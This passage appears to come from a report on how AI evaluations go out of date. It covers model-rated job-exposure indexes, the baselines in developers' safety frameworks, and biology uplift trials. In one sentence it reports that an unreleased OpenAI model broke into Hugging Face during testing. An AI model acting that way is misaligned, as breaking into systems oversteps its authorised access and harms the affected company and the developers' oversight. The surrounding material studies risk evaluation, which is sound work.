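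Part of the spread may come from an undated phrase in Appendix A.1, "the most powerful OpenAI large language model". Every rater was given the same wording, but one model may take it to mean GPT-4 and another GPT-5. One may apply the 2,000-word limit while another may disregard it. The experiment can't separate differences in judgement from differences in the system each rater assumed. The researchers warn that re-running an old rubric with a new model introduces a systematic bias relative to the original scores, Northwestern University reports.

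Henseke, Davies and colleagues (2025) found a similar problem in Britain in *Nine Raters, One Index*. In the current version of the paper, nine models, some of them from 2026, rate 44 kinds of task in 25 groups of occupations. The rubric keeps the four classes but lowers the threshold from a 50% time saving to 25%. The share of British jobs scoring above 0.5 ranged from under 0.1% to 38%, depending only on which model did the rating. Switching between versions of the same company's model changed the ratings as much as switching companies. The order of the jobs was much more stable, with correlations between raters of 0.74 to 0.92, so Henseke and colleagues use ranks rather than levels in their economic analysis.

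Henseke and colleagues treat each rating as the sum of the true exposure, a bias common to all raters, a bias particular to one rater or a group of related raters, and random noise. Averaging over many raters reduces the last two but not the common bias. If every model on a panel overrates AI because they all learned from the same enthusiastic articles, the panel's average will be too high even though the models agree.

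Raters can agree closely. Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink asked how feasible it would be to train AI on each task by reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a system for success. Their three raters first decided whether the task was physical, then scored the others on eight questions, such as whether anyone can check the result. Across occupations, the main rater's scores correlated at 0.97 with those of each other rater. The narrower questions may explain this, although agreement was also easier because 44% of tasks scored zero for being physical. The raters' average scores also differed, which a correlation doesn't show. One rater averaged 33 points out of 100 and the others 29, a far smaller spread than Yin and colleagues found.

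### Rubrics rewritten for agents

Other teams changed the rubric's text as well as the rater. In *Jobs' AI Exposure Should Be Measured from Evidence, Not Model Priors* (May 2026), Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi rewrote the class definitions around a "2026 agentic AI system", meaning one that can carry out several steps with tools. Under the new E1 definition, the system works with an ordinary browser and office software. Three open-weight models rated 18,796 occupation-task pairs, once from the task description alone and once with retrieved news articles, research abstracts and facts about the workplace.

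The evidence made the ratings much steadier. Raising the sampling temperature (a setting for how random a model's answers are) from 0 to 1 changed more than 20% of the labels without the evidence, but under 1.6% with it. It is less clear whether the evidence made the ratings more accurate. Human and automatic judges preferred the labels based on evidence in over 72% of the disputed cases, but they may simply like answers with better justifications. In their November paper, the same researchers decline to count such pairwise comparisons as evidence because they had selected the items themselves.

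The November paper uses seven open-weight models and describes the assumed model in more detail, as an advanced chatbot that can reason, plan, browse the public web and use office programs with the worker's own access rights. It has no custom links to company systems, no proprietary data and no body. Without evidence and with raters weighted equally, the average task score was 0.465, up from 0.348 under the 2023 labels. With the evidence, it was 0.311.

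That last figure is lower than in 2023, even though the assumed model is far more capable. AI has not become worse at office work, so the fall must come from a change in the measurement. In the version adjusted to Claude usage, for example, the exposure of court reporters falls from 0.96 to 0.21, while that of paralegals rises from 0.53 to 0.86. Machine transcription has not become worse since 2023 either. The likely reason for the court reporters' fall is that the new instructions base the label on whatever takes up most of the time in a task, which for a court reporter may be sitting through the hearing.

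In *The Delegation Divide*, Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño (2026) specified their assumed model better than anyone else in this group. Their rubric defines it as "publicly available AI agents as of October 2026", lists what these can do (run code, browse, operate a computer, handle files) and excludes robots. They published the rubric's hash, so any change to the text can be detected. A scorer in 2028 will know what the 2026 raters were told to assume, but not which product they had in mind. The index measures whether a worker could hand a task over to an agent. By this measure, 35.2% of working time worldwide goes to tasks that are at least partly delegable, and 2.5% to tasks an agent could take over completely.

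A public-sector study shows why the date matters. In *AI and the Division of Labor in Public Sector Jobs and Teams*, Ledingham, Hollins and colleagues (2026) extracted 2.7 million tasks from UK Civil Service vacancies posted between 2018 and 2026, then had eight models estimate how much of each task "current AI systems" could perform. They estimate that the exposed work accounts for about £7.5 billion of a £21.1 billion salary bill. They also find that jobs with exposure one standard deviation higher had 10.4% fewer postings in the second year after ChatGPT's release. The two results require different assumed models, because the salary figure concerns what AI can do now, while managers who cut hiring in 2024 could respond only to the AI of 2024, or to what they expected of it.

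The order of occupations has changed much less than their exposure levels. Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño's index correlates at 0.93 with the 2023 scores, and the November index adjusted to usage has a rank correlation of about 0.9 with them. Most of this agreement probably reflects the difference between desk work and physical work, which any of these rubrics will pick up. If only E1 tasks count, the rank correlation in the November paper drops to 0.54. The 2023 scores are still good enough for comparing accountants with bricklayers, but not for comparing accountants with paralegals or counting the workers above a threshold.

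### Four causes of a changed score

A score can change for at least four reasons, and most comparisons between old and new scores mix them:

- The assumed model changes. Raters have to imagine a system with web access instead of one without.
- The wording changes. The classes, the examples or the order of the instructions are different, although the imagined system is the same.
- The rater changes. Another person or model applies the same text.
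- The evidence changes. The rater sees articles, test results or facts about the workplace that earlier raters did not have.

Only the first reflects progress in AI, and the others can be just as large. Eloundou and colleagues tried two slightly different versions of their rubric on GPT-4, and the average β across 750 occupations was 0.33 with one and 0.26 with the other, a difference of about a fifth from wording alone. In the study by Yin and colleagues, changing the rater moved the average from 0.14 to 0.51. In the November paper, adding evidence and some new instructions lowered the average from 0.465 to 0.311.

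| Comparison | Assumed model | Wording | Rater | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eloundou and colleagues, two GPT-4 prompts | Same | Changed | Same | None |
| Eloundou and colleagues, people and GPT-4 | Same | Slightly changed | Changed | None |
| Yin and colleagues, three newer raters | Same text, no date | Same | Changed | None |
| Mouchel and colleagues (November), with and without context | Same | Partly changed | Same | Changed |
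| Mouchel and colleagues (November), new index and 2023 labels | Changed | Changed | Changed | Changed in two of four versions |
| Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño, new index and 2023 scores | Changed | Changed | Changed | None |

None of these comparisons changes only the assumed model, so none can show how much exposure has risen because AI improved. Mouchel and colleagues acknowledge that each of their comparisons with the 2023 labels "changes more than one thing at once". Even in their test of evidence, the raters who received the articles were also told to break each task into parts. An index that Lund and colleagues describe may come closest to isolating the assumed model. It scores occupations at five stated levels of AI, from narrow machine learning to agents.

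### Changing one thing at a time

A *bridging design* separates the causes by changing one thing at a time between the old assessment and the new one. Before starting, the analyst draws a sample of tasks and fixes everything else that could affect the result. This includes the task list, because O\*NET has dropped and added tasks since 2023, and the task weights, which differ between studies. Eloundou and colleagues counted an occupation's core tasks double, while Mouchel and colleagues weight tasks by estimated working time.

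The rater should change first. The early version of GPT-4 that rated the tasks in 2023 may no longer be available, but this step needs only its stored labels. The new rater applies the 2023 text unchanged, and the difference between its labels and the stored ones is the effect of changing the rater. Some of that difference may come from the system the new rater assumes, because the text doesn't date the model it refers to. The analyst can check by asking the rater which system it assumed, or by repeating the step with "GPT-3.5" written into the text.

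Next, the analyst changes the wording but keeps the old limits. This is harder than it sounds, because the 2023 rubric describes its assumed model in several places. For example, the 2,000-word limit appears in the opening paragraph and again among the examples of E2. The analyst should first gather every statement about what the AI can do into one paragraph. In the third step, the analyst changes only that paragraph. The analyst adds the evidence last, without any new instructions.

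Here is an invented example with 100 equally weighted tasks:

| Step | E0 | E1 | E2 | β | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored 2023 labels | 50 | 14 | 36 | 0.32 | |
| New rater | 56 | 16 | 28 | 0.30 | −0.02 |
| New wording | 62 | 16 | 22 | 0.27 | −0.03 |
| New assumed model | 54 | 34 | 12 | 0.40 | +0.13 |
| Evidence added | 60 | 30 | 10 | 0.35 | −0.05 |

In this example, three years of progress in AI raised exposure by 0.13, but the other three changes offset most of the increase, so the first and last rows differ by only 0.03. A reader who saw only those two rows would conclude that progress in AI had raised exposure by 0.03.

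The size of each step can depend on the order of the steps. To check, the analyst can restore the old assumed model in the last row. If β then falls from 0.35 to 0.24, the effect of the assumed model is 0.11 at the end of the sequence and 0.13 in the middle, and the report should give both figures. The articles used in this check should date from before the 2023 labelling, because a rater who reads about the AI of 2026 may forget the old model's limits.

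Random variation also sets a minimum sample size. Suppose that 20% of labels change from one run to the next, as Mouchel and colleagues found at the extremes of temperature, and that each change moves a task by half a point in either direction. With 100 tasks, the average has a standard error of about 0.022, so the first step in the example could be random variation alone. With 1,000 tasks, the standard error falls to about 0.007. Once the new rater is in place, each of the other three causes can be old or new, which gives eight combinations. Running all eight on 1,000 tasks, five times each, takes 40,000 ratings, compared with about 263,000 in the November paper.

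Repeating the ratings won't reveal a bias that all the raters share, so the design also needs people to rate some of the tasks without seeing the models' answers. Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño had 300 tasks rated this way and found close agreement with their models, with a kappa of 0.85 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). But people can share the models' misconceptions. A timed trial in which workers do the task with and without AI would be better evidence than ratings by either people or models, though it would cost far more per task.

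### Credit for software that does not exist yet

Even a perfect bridging design leaves one number open, the weight of 0.5 on E2. Most of the difference between the November labels and those of 2023 is in this class. GPT-4 put 41.4% of tasks in E2 or E3, while the newer raters, with evidence, put between 12% and 24% there. Most of them also gave E1 more often than GPT-4 had. Mouchel and colleagues recalculated the number of US workers in occupations with exposure above 0.5 for several weights:

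| Weight on E2 and E3 | 2023 labels | 2026 index with evidence | 2026 index with evidence, adjusted to Claude usage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.5 million | 13.9 million | 8.6 million |
| 0.25 | 10.5 million | 23.9 million | 16.8 million |
| 0.5 | 36.2 million | 39.0 million | 30.1 million |
| 0.75 | 61.5 million | 46.0 million | 38.0 million |
| 1 | 74.1 million | 48.7 million | 45.0 million |

Both new indexes count more exposed workers than the 2023 labels do when the weight is 0, and far fewer when it is 1. The same ratings can therefore support either the claim that exposure has grown since 2023 or the claim that it was exaggerated in 2023, depending on the weight chosen.

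Mouchel and colleagues argue that no data can settle this choice, because the weight expresses how much unrealized potential should count today. Henseke and colleagues instead interpret the 0.5 as a scenario in which about half of the technically feasible software comes into use in the near term. Under that interpretation, data would help, at least in hindsight. An analyst could count how many of the tasks labelled E2 in 2023 now have suitable software on the market, which would show how good the 2023 raters were at imagining products. But this count would not determine the weight for today's E2 tasks, which depend on different software, or whether a ministry should spend its retraining budget on jobs that are exposed now or on jobs that might be in five years.

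The right weight for E2 tasks depends on the use. An economist explaining the hiring figures for 2024 should set it near 0, because software that had not been built could not do any work that year. A planner designing a four-year degree has reason to set it near 1. An index meant for both should report results with the weight at 0 and at 1. It could also separate the E2 tasks for which suitable software was on sale on a stated date from those for which it was not. The first group can then be checked against the market, and the disputed weight applies only to the second.

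## Fixed and moving baselines

The assumed model is the system under assessment, and the baseline is what the assessor compares it with. Either can go out of date without the other. The 2023 job-exposure rubric compared a worker who has a language model with the same worker without one, but by 2026 so many office workers use AI every day that the worker without it is becoming hard to find. Even if a threat assessment specifies every setting of its model, readers will not know what "significantly helps an attacker" means unless they know what the attacker would have used instead.

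### The baselines in the frameworks

The three large developers use different baselines, and each developer uses more than one:

| Developer | Threshold | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Known biological or chemical threats ("High") | "unlimited access to baseline of tools available in 2021" |
| OpenAI | AI self-improvement ("High") | its researchers' "2024 baseline" |
| OpenAI | Cyberattacks ("High") | "existing bottlenecks", with no date |
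| Anthropic | Novel chemical or biological weapons | "a world with access only to the best AI models as of 2023" |
| Anthropic | Known chemical or biological weapons | Not stated |
| Google | Misuse, including weapons and cyberattacks | "a baseline without generative AI" |
| Google | Faster AI research | "historical rates" of progress, with no date |

OpenAI fixes its baseline at a date for everything an attacker might use, including laboratory equipment and ordinary software. Google excludes only generative AI, so its baseline moves as other technology improves. For example, if contract laboratories become cheaper, Google's baseline rises and OpenAI's does not. Anthropic gives the 2023 models as an example of a baseline in a footnote. That baseline includes the help an attacker could get from GPT-4, which Google would count as uplift.

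Suppose, using invented figures, that a novice completes one difficult step in making a weapon 5% of the time with the tools of 2021, 6% with everything on sale in 2026 except generative AI, 8% with the best AI models of 2023, and 20% with a new model. The new model makes success 4 times as likely by OpenAI's baseline, 3.3 times by Google's and 2.5 times by Anthropic's. A rule that called for stronger safeguards when a model made success at least three times as likely would apply at OpenAI and Google but not at Anthropic.

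Some thresholds need no baseline. OpenAI's "Critical" level for cybersecurity describes an ability outright, so the company could place Astra at that level without working out what attackers could do if they didn't have it. Such a threshold stays fixed when the baseline changes, but reaching it does not show how much the model adds to attackers' abilities.

OpenAI has kept the 2021 date so far. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company complies with Californian and European rules, repeats the wording on known biological and chemical threats almost exactly. When it published that document in May 2026, OpenAI (2026) still called the older Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach, but in August it announced a revision. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, says OpenAI made this decision because an unreleased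 OpenAI model broke into the AI company Hugging Face during testing and because Astra appeared to be near the Critical cyber level. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes changes to monitoring, alignment and security, but none to baselines. On 1 September OpenAI was still applying the April 2025 framework to Astra.

The May document adds a second comparison. Its lowest tier for weapons covers models that offer "minimal advantage compared to publicly available information or search engines". This baseline has no date, and search engines now answer many questions with AI-written text. If a model offered a novice little more than a 2026 search engine but much more than the tools of 2021, it would be in Tier 1 by the 2026 baseline and Tier 2 by the 2021 baseline.

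### How small steps add up

The argument for a fixed baseline starts from what happens when a developer compares each model only with the one before it:

1. The developer may release a model if it raises an attacker's odds of success by no more than a set limit over the baseline.
2. The baseline is the previous model.
3. Each released model becomes the baseline for the next.
4. Each increase comes on top of the earlier ones.

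If a developer compares each model only with the previous one, the attacker's odds of success can rise indefinitely even though every model passes. Suppose a model passes if it raises the odds (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) by no more than 25%, and each of five generations raises them by 20%. The odds end up at 1.2⁵, or about 2.5, times their original value, so an attacker who began with a 20% chance of success now has about a 38% chance. If the developer had compared every model with the original baseline, the second generation would have failed, because its odds are 44% above that baseline. To keep the total increase over five generations within 25%, the developer would have to limit each generation's increase to about 4.6%.

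Small steps are also much harder to measure. If the baseline success rate is 20%, a trial needs about 2,800 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 20% rise in the odds at the usual 5% significance level. A developer that compared each new model with the previous one, using 100 people per group, would more likely than not find no significant difference in any of five successive trials. With a fixed baseline, about 90 people per group would give an 80% chance of detecting the total rise over all five generations.

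The assumption that increases add up is the easiest to dispute. Better advice stops helping once the attacker's main obstacle is poor laboratory skill, so the increases may level off. Defenders improve too, and a new model may have stronger safeguards than the one it replaces. But the conclusion requires only that the increases outweigh the decreases over time, even if some steps are smaller than the last. A developer that assesses only the latest step would not notice if this happened.

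None of the three developers defines its thresholds by comparison with the previous model, but they do make comparisons with earlier models when deciding which models need a full assessment. Under OpenAI's framework, a model fine-tuned by the company from one below the High threshold ordinarily needs no additional safety measures, unless there is reason to think its abilities have grown significantly. Each update in a long series of modest ones could qualify for that exemption. Google guards against this by comparing a new version with the last one that went through a full assessment, even if other versions came between them. If a 25% increase triggered a new assessment and each update brought a 20% increase, Google's method would require a new assessment at the second update.

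The baseline can also be a competitor's model instead of the developer's own predecessor. If three companies take turns, each releasing a model 20% above the best one already public, the odds reach about 2.5 times their original value after five releases, even though no company released anything much more dangerous than what attackers already had.

### The case for a moving baseline

A developer deciding whether to release a model needs to know what difference the release would make. In the invented example above, a novice succeeded 5% of the time with the tools of 2021 and 20% of the time with the new model. Suppose a competitor's public model already raises the novice's success rate to 18%. Withholding the new model would then lower the rate only from 20% to 18%. A comparison with a fixed 2021 baseline does not show this. Once models have passed that baseline, every later model passes it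 too, so the comparison no longer distinguishes a release that changes little from one that changes a lot.

Anthropic makes a broader version of this argument in the introduction to its current policy. In its earlier policy, it promised to bring the risk from its own models down to an acceptable level whatever other companies did. It now argues that society cares about the total risk. If one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace of development, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic wrote that this situation had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for. Anthropic has an obvious interest in this conclusion because it wants to keep building models, but the arithmetic holds as long as the alternatives really are equivalent.

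That condition is hard to meet, because a competitor's model is an equal substitute only if attackers can get the same help from it at a similar price and its safeguards are no harder to defeat. The model also has to stay available, and a hosted model may not, as the suspension of Claude Fable 5 showed. A comparison with open-weight models is therefore a much better reason to discount a risk than a comparison with hosted ones.

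The argument that a model adds no risk because substitutes exist causes trouble when every developer uses it, even if the substitutes are perfect. If three identical public models each give the novice a 20% chance of success, removing any one changes nothing, so each company can truthfully report that its own model adds no risk. Removing all three would cut the chance to 6%, the figure for everything on sale except generative AI. A moving baseline correctly measures the effect of each company's own decision, but it leaves no company responsible for the 14-point increase that the three models cause together.

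### Marginal risk clauses

Anthropic defines *marginal risk analysis* as arguing that the risks from its own systems are relatively lower once one considers the risks that other AI systems unavoidably pose. All three developers allow some form of it, with very different conditions:

| Developer | When other developers' models count | Who approves | What the developer must disclose |
|---|---|---|---|
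| Anthropic | Industry-wide risk is high, and the company justifies going ahead partly by marginal risk | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer; also the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust if the analysis plays "a major role" | How its models and safeguards compare with competitors', how this affected the assessment, the benefits of continuing, and its efforts to warn the public and encourage regulation |
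| OpenAI | Another developer has a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards | Company leadership, on the advice of its Safety Advisory Group | That it is adjusting its safeguards, with information showing that they remain stronger than the other developer's |
| Google | The company is judging whether the remaining risk of misuse is acceptable | The "appropriate governance function", which it does not name | Nothing specific to marginal risk |

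Anthropic's disclosure rules are the most detailed. Its Risk Reports must acknowledge when a model poses significant risk in absolute terms, even if it adds little to the risk from competitors' models. If Anthropic relies "partly" on the argument that a model adds little risk, it must make extra disclosures. If that argument plays "a major role", it also needs explicit approval from the board and the trust, a body of trustees that helps choose the company's directors. The policy's weak point is that it does not define where "partly" ends and "a major role" begins.

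OpenAI's clause sets the strictest condition on the outcome. The company must confirm rigorously that the other system exists, judge that weaker safeguards would not meaningfully increase overall risk, and remain more protective than the other developer. Two companies with this clause could not take turns undercutting each other, because the one with weaker safeguards could not invoke it. Both could still weaken their safeguards in response to a third company whose safeguards were weaker than theirs. The framework covers a competitor that develops or releases such a system, while OpenAI's announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), mentions only a release. The difference matters because an outsider would struggle to confirm anything about an unreleased model.

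The OpenAI framework also allows a similar result under fewer conditions. When the Safety Advisory Group reviews whether any deployment's safeguards are sufficient, it considers the "baseline risk from other deployments", meaning other companies' models and what is publicly known of their safeguards. The conditions on public acknowledgement and stronger protection apply to the separate marginal risk clause, not to this review. OpenAI could therefore give a competitor's model some weight in an ordinary decision without announcing it. The *Frontier Governance Framework* has no marginal risk clause of its own.

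Google considers other public models among other factors. It reasons that if those models are similarly capable and have few safeguards, its own release probably adds little risk. For protecting a model's weights against theft, Google may accept security that matches what others apply to similar models. Two companies with that rule could each justify their security by pointing to the other's. Google leaves competitors' models out when it weighs the deployment safeguards for systems that speed up or automate AI research, probably because much of that danger arises inside the company. It aims to inform governments if a model at a critical level poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety. It is unclear whether that would include a risk Google had accepted because other models already posed it.

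Comparison with competitors can also make the rules stricter. Anthropic promises that if it has strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model can make a strong case for safety, it will match or exceed their overall risk reduction and delay its own models until it does. If Anthropic has a clear lead with a highly capable model, it must make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and it cannot use competitors' conduct as an excuse.

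### Control groups without AI

Measuring uplift over a world without AI requires a control group that works without it, which METR struggled to maintain in its studies of software developers. In its first productivity experiment, in early 2025, METR randomly assigned whether a developer could use AI on each task. When it began a larger version that August, more developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI, and between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably changed who signed up, and it could not reliably time people who ran several AI agents at once. In February 2026, it announced that it was changing the design because the new data gave an unreliable signal.

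METR expected the missing developers and tasks to make AI look less useful than it was. In an invented example, AI saves 10% of the time on 60 tasks and 50% on another 40, for an average saving of 26%. If developers withhold 20 of those 40, the average over the remaining 80 tasks is 20%. If they withhold all 40, it is 10%. Random assignment does not correct this, because developers withhold the tasks before the researcher assigns them.

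The same problem would be more serious in a threat assessment, where underestimating uplift can lead a developer to release a model without adequate safeguards. Members of the control group may also break the rules by using AI. Suppose a task has a 20% success rate without AI and 38% with it, but three in ten members of the control group secretly use a model. The control group will then succeed about 25% of the time, and the measured uplift will fall from 18 percentage points to less than 13. If the control group has ordinary internet access, its members may get AI help without breaking the rules, since an AI-written answer may appear above the search results.

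Strict supervision can stop a control group from using AI, but it cannot make the participants equivalent to people in 2021. A student who has relied on a chatbot throughout a degree may search the literature less well than a student did five years earlier. Without the chatbot, the control group would then perform worse than the real 2021 baseline, which would exaggerate the uplift. Using students who have avoided AI altogether might prevent this problem, but they are now unusual in other ways. OpenAI's 2024 research baseline has a similar weakness, because staff who joined later have no 2024 output at the company to compare against.

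### Keeping an old baseline measurable

Researchers can reuse archived results from an earlier control group instead of recruiting a new one. Besides the final success rate, they need the original instructions, materials, recruitment criteria, time limits and raw answers, so that graders can mark old and new work together without knowing which is which. These records must have been kept at the time, since nobody can go back and collect 2021 data now. The main danger is that something other than AI has changed. If better laboratory kits have raised the success rate without AI from 20% to 25%, a comparison with the archive will overstate the model's effect by 5 percentage points. A small new control group, even an imperfect one, can reveal a large shift of this kind.

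An old open-weight model can serve as a permanent comparison, because researchers can keep a copy and run it again years later. Participants may also object less to working with an outdated model than to working with none. An old open-weight model best suits Anthropic's 2023 baseline, but GPT-4 was probably the best model of that year, and OpenAI never released its weights. Open-weight models from 2023, such as Meta's Llama 2, were weaker, so using one would make a new model's uplift look larger than it would against the baseline Anthropic describes. Researchers would also have to preserve the old scaffold, because a better one would raise the baseline.

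Researchers cannot treat an old model as a no-AI baseline, but they can link two experiments to compare the latest model with no AI. If an archived trial found that the old model multiplied the odds of success by 1.5 compared with no AI, and a new trial finds that the latest model doubles them compared with the old one, the combined estimate is 1.5 × 2, or three times the odds without AI. The uncertainty grows with each link. If each estimate could be too high or too low by a factor of 1.5, the combined range runs from about 1.7 to 5.3. The calculation also assumes that the old model helps today's participants as much as it helped the original ones. The comparison is easier for tests that involve no people, because the assessor can run the old model on every new set of questions and report both scores.

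Reporting both baselines takes little extra work once the data exist. For the novice in the earlier example, the statement could read: "Success is 4 times as likely as with the tools of 2021, and 1.1 times as likely as with the best model that the public could use on 1 December 2026." The assessment should name the competing model and describe its safeguards, because the second figure may change with the next release or withdrawal. It should also specify in advance which figure will be used for which decision, so that the developer can't quote whichever is more convenient. The comparison with 2021 should determine how strong the safeguards must be, and the comparison with the best available model should inform whether holding this one back would help. If the first figure keeps rising while the second stays near 1, only limits that bind all developers will stop the increase, because no single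 developer can stop it by withholding its own model.

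## How long a threat assessment stays valid

An *uplift study* compares people who attempt a task with an AI model's help to people who attempt it without. Suppose a model gave novices substantial help with a dangerous task in one such study, and a different model gave no significant help in another. A year later, the first result is probably still a fair guide to what AI can do for a novice, but the second may be no guide at all, even if the researchers made no mistakes.

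### Why findings of no help expire first

A finding that AI substantially helps attackers stays valid as long as at least one available system gives that help, and later systems are usually at least as capable. The finding can lapse if the developer withdraws the model or strengthens its safeguards, or if defenders remove the weakness that attackers relied on. These changes all require deliberate action, and the developer of an open-weight model cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded.

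A finding of no significant help covers only the model, the users and the elicitation in that study. A reader who goes from "model M did not help" to "AI does not help" relies on four premises:

1. Novices with M did not do significantly better in the trial than novices without it.
2. The trial was large enough to detect any help that would matter.
3. Real attackers would get no more out of M than the participants did.
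4. No other available system would help them more than M.

The first premise records an event, so it stays true. Whether the second is true was settled when the trial ended. The third weakens gradually as people learn to use M and build tools around it. The fourth expires, sometimes on the day a rival model is released and before the researchers have published anything. Inability arguments in safety cases also need the fourth premise if readers apply them to AI in general. Inferring "AI helps" from "M helped" does not need it, because a better model elsewhere only strengthens that conclusion.

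### Uplift studies from 2024 to 2026

RAND, a US research organization, published one of the first such studies in January 2024. Thirty-six people, some of them experts, planned a biological attack on paper, using either the internet alone or the internet and one of two language models. Graders found no significant difference in how workable the plans were. Compared with participants who had only the internet, those with one model scored slightly lower and those with the other slightly higher. RAND did not name the models, so readers cannot tell which systems the finding covers. The models also had their ordinary safeguards and refused some requests, which may have hidden part of what they could do.

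OpenAI reported a larger trial of GPT-4 the same month, with 50 biologists who had doctorates and 50 students. They also worked on paper, but with a research version of the model that refused less often. Access to GPT-4 raised the biologists' average accuracy score by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale and the students' by 0.25. Neither difference was statistically significant. Both studies tested models from 2023, so they are now mainly of historical interest.

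Developers' more recent trials have found larger effects. In Anthropic's 2025 trial of Claude Opus 4.5, biologists with doctorates scored 1.97 times as high on a virology planning task with the model as with the internet alone. In a trial reported in the company's 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, experts averaged 0.64 out of 1 with AI and 0.37 without. That difference was significant, although graders judged none of the plans fully workable. These trials test planning rather than laboratory work, and the company that sells the model runs them.

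Two studies from outside the large developers appeared eight days apart in February 2026 and seem to contradict each other. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested novices on eight sets of biology tasks done at a computer. Ten people without a science background answered the written and multiple-choice questions over two months, and 47 people with science backgrounds and some programming experience did the coding tasks. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts on three of the four sets that had expert scores.

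Hong, Kleinman and colleagues at Active Site found no such advantage in a real laboratory (*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, 2026). They recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Participants worked without guidance on five tasks that together model producing a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with safety filters switched off. The other 76 had the internet but no AI. Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without (6.6%) completed the three core tasks.

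The two results are compatible because the tasks are so different. A model can answer a written question by itself, but it can't do the physical work of a laboratory experiment. Both groups in the laboratory rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. A positive finding is therefore much more likely to hold for later models than for other kinds of work. Zhang and colleagues also found that the models alone often outscored the novices who used them, so the participants weren't using all the help the models could give. This is a reason to doubt the third premise, since users with more practice could do better with the same models.

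There is still little evidence from laboratories. In December 2025, researchers at Los Alamos National Laboratory reported another hands-on trial, which had only about ten participants and found a slight benefit that was not significant. *Press the Red Button, Dave*, a 2026 commentary on that trial, argues that the usual benchmark scores miss what matters most in biology.

### No effect, or too few people

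"No significant difference" can mean that a model made little difference or that the trial was too small to show one. Hong and colleagues planned for 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to finish the core tasks. Specialists and experienced forecasters, asked separately, predicted 12% for the internet group and 27% for the AI group. So few people finished in either group that the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. When 6.6% of people succeed unaided, a trial needs about 400 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting a doubling.

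A true null result requires a confidence interval that excludes every effect large enough to matter. In the Active Site trial, the 95% interval ran from 0.24 to 2.62 times the internet group's success rate. If the true rate without AI is 6.6%, the rate with AI could plausibly be anywhere from about 1.6% to 17%. This is a true null result for the models tested if only a tripling would matter, but it is inconclusive if a doubling would. If a doubling would matter, the second premise was already false when the trial was published, regardless of what newer models could do.

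Other results from the same trial point to modest help. For 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked, more people in the AI group than in the internet group reached the step. In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the internet group (P = 0.059). An analysis that pooled all the tasks estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62. Hong and colleagues added this analysis after low completion rates had weakened their planned one, so it deserves less weight than a pre-specified result. Even so, saying that AI probably helped a little, but probably not a great deal, summarizes the trial better than saying it had no effect.

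Developers often have to act on evidence that is just as inconclusive. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections in 2025. The company had not established that the model crossed its threshold for chemical and biological weapons, but it could not rule that out. OpenAI did the same with GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent. Both companies treated an inconclusive result as positive, which is the cautious choice when the burden of safeguards is much smaller than the harm they might prevent.

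### The delay before publication

The table shows how far these studies had fallen behind the leading models by the time readers saw them. Often more than one model could be considered the strongest, so the last column names one of them.

| Study | Run | Published | Newest model tested | A leading public model at publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAND | 2023 | January 2024 | Two unnamed models | GPT-4 Turbo |
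| OpenAI | By January 2024 | January 2024 | GPT-4 | GPT-4 Turbo |
| Anthropic, Opus 4.5 trial | 2025 | November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
| Hong and colleagues | 26 June to 22 August 2025 | 18 February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.1 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Over two months (written tasks) | 26 February 2026 | Several models | Claude Opus 4.6 |
| Anthropic, Mythos trial | 2026 | April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Claude Opus 4.6 |

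Developers can publish a trial together with the model it tested, or before the public can use that model, as Anthropic did with Mythos. Independent researchers usually have to wait for access and then recruit participants. Hong and colleagues published 180 days after their last session, when the newest model they tested was about half a year old. That is quick for this field, compared with the median of 474 days that Gabashvili found across research on language models. But participants had GPT-5 for only the last 12 sessions and Claude Opus 4.1 for the last five, so the result is mostly about models released before July 2025.

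In an essay for METR, a researcher on the Active Site trial writes that developers typically have days or a few weeks between finishing a model and planning its release. The trial took four people more than a year of focused work and cost $1.9 million. The researcher considers skilled staff a bigger obstacle than money, and proposes a separate series of trials, perhaps two a year, to check whether the quicker benchmark tests can be trusted.

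Governments can give testers more time before a release. In mid-2026, OpenAI initially offered GPT-5.6 only to "trusted partners" because the US government wanted time to assess its capabilities, according to *New Model Releases From OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Meta* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026). An eight-week laboratory trial would require a delay of several months, including time to recruit participants and analyse the results.

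### Outlooks that state their own period

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's authority on computer security, states the period its assessments cover. *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat*, from January 2024, covered the next two years. The NCSC replaced it after fifteen months with *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*.

The first outlook assumed "no significant breakthrough in transformative AI" and advised readers to keep that assumption under review. This was good practice, but the condition was too extreme to be useful. NCSC's example of transformative AI was artificial general intelligence, a hypothetical system that surpasses people at most intellectual tasks, and models could become far better at hacking without coming close to that. The second outlook drops the assumption and warns that "Technical surprise is likely."

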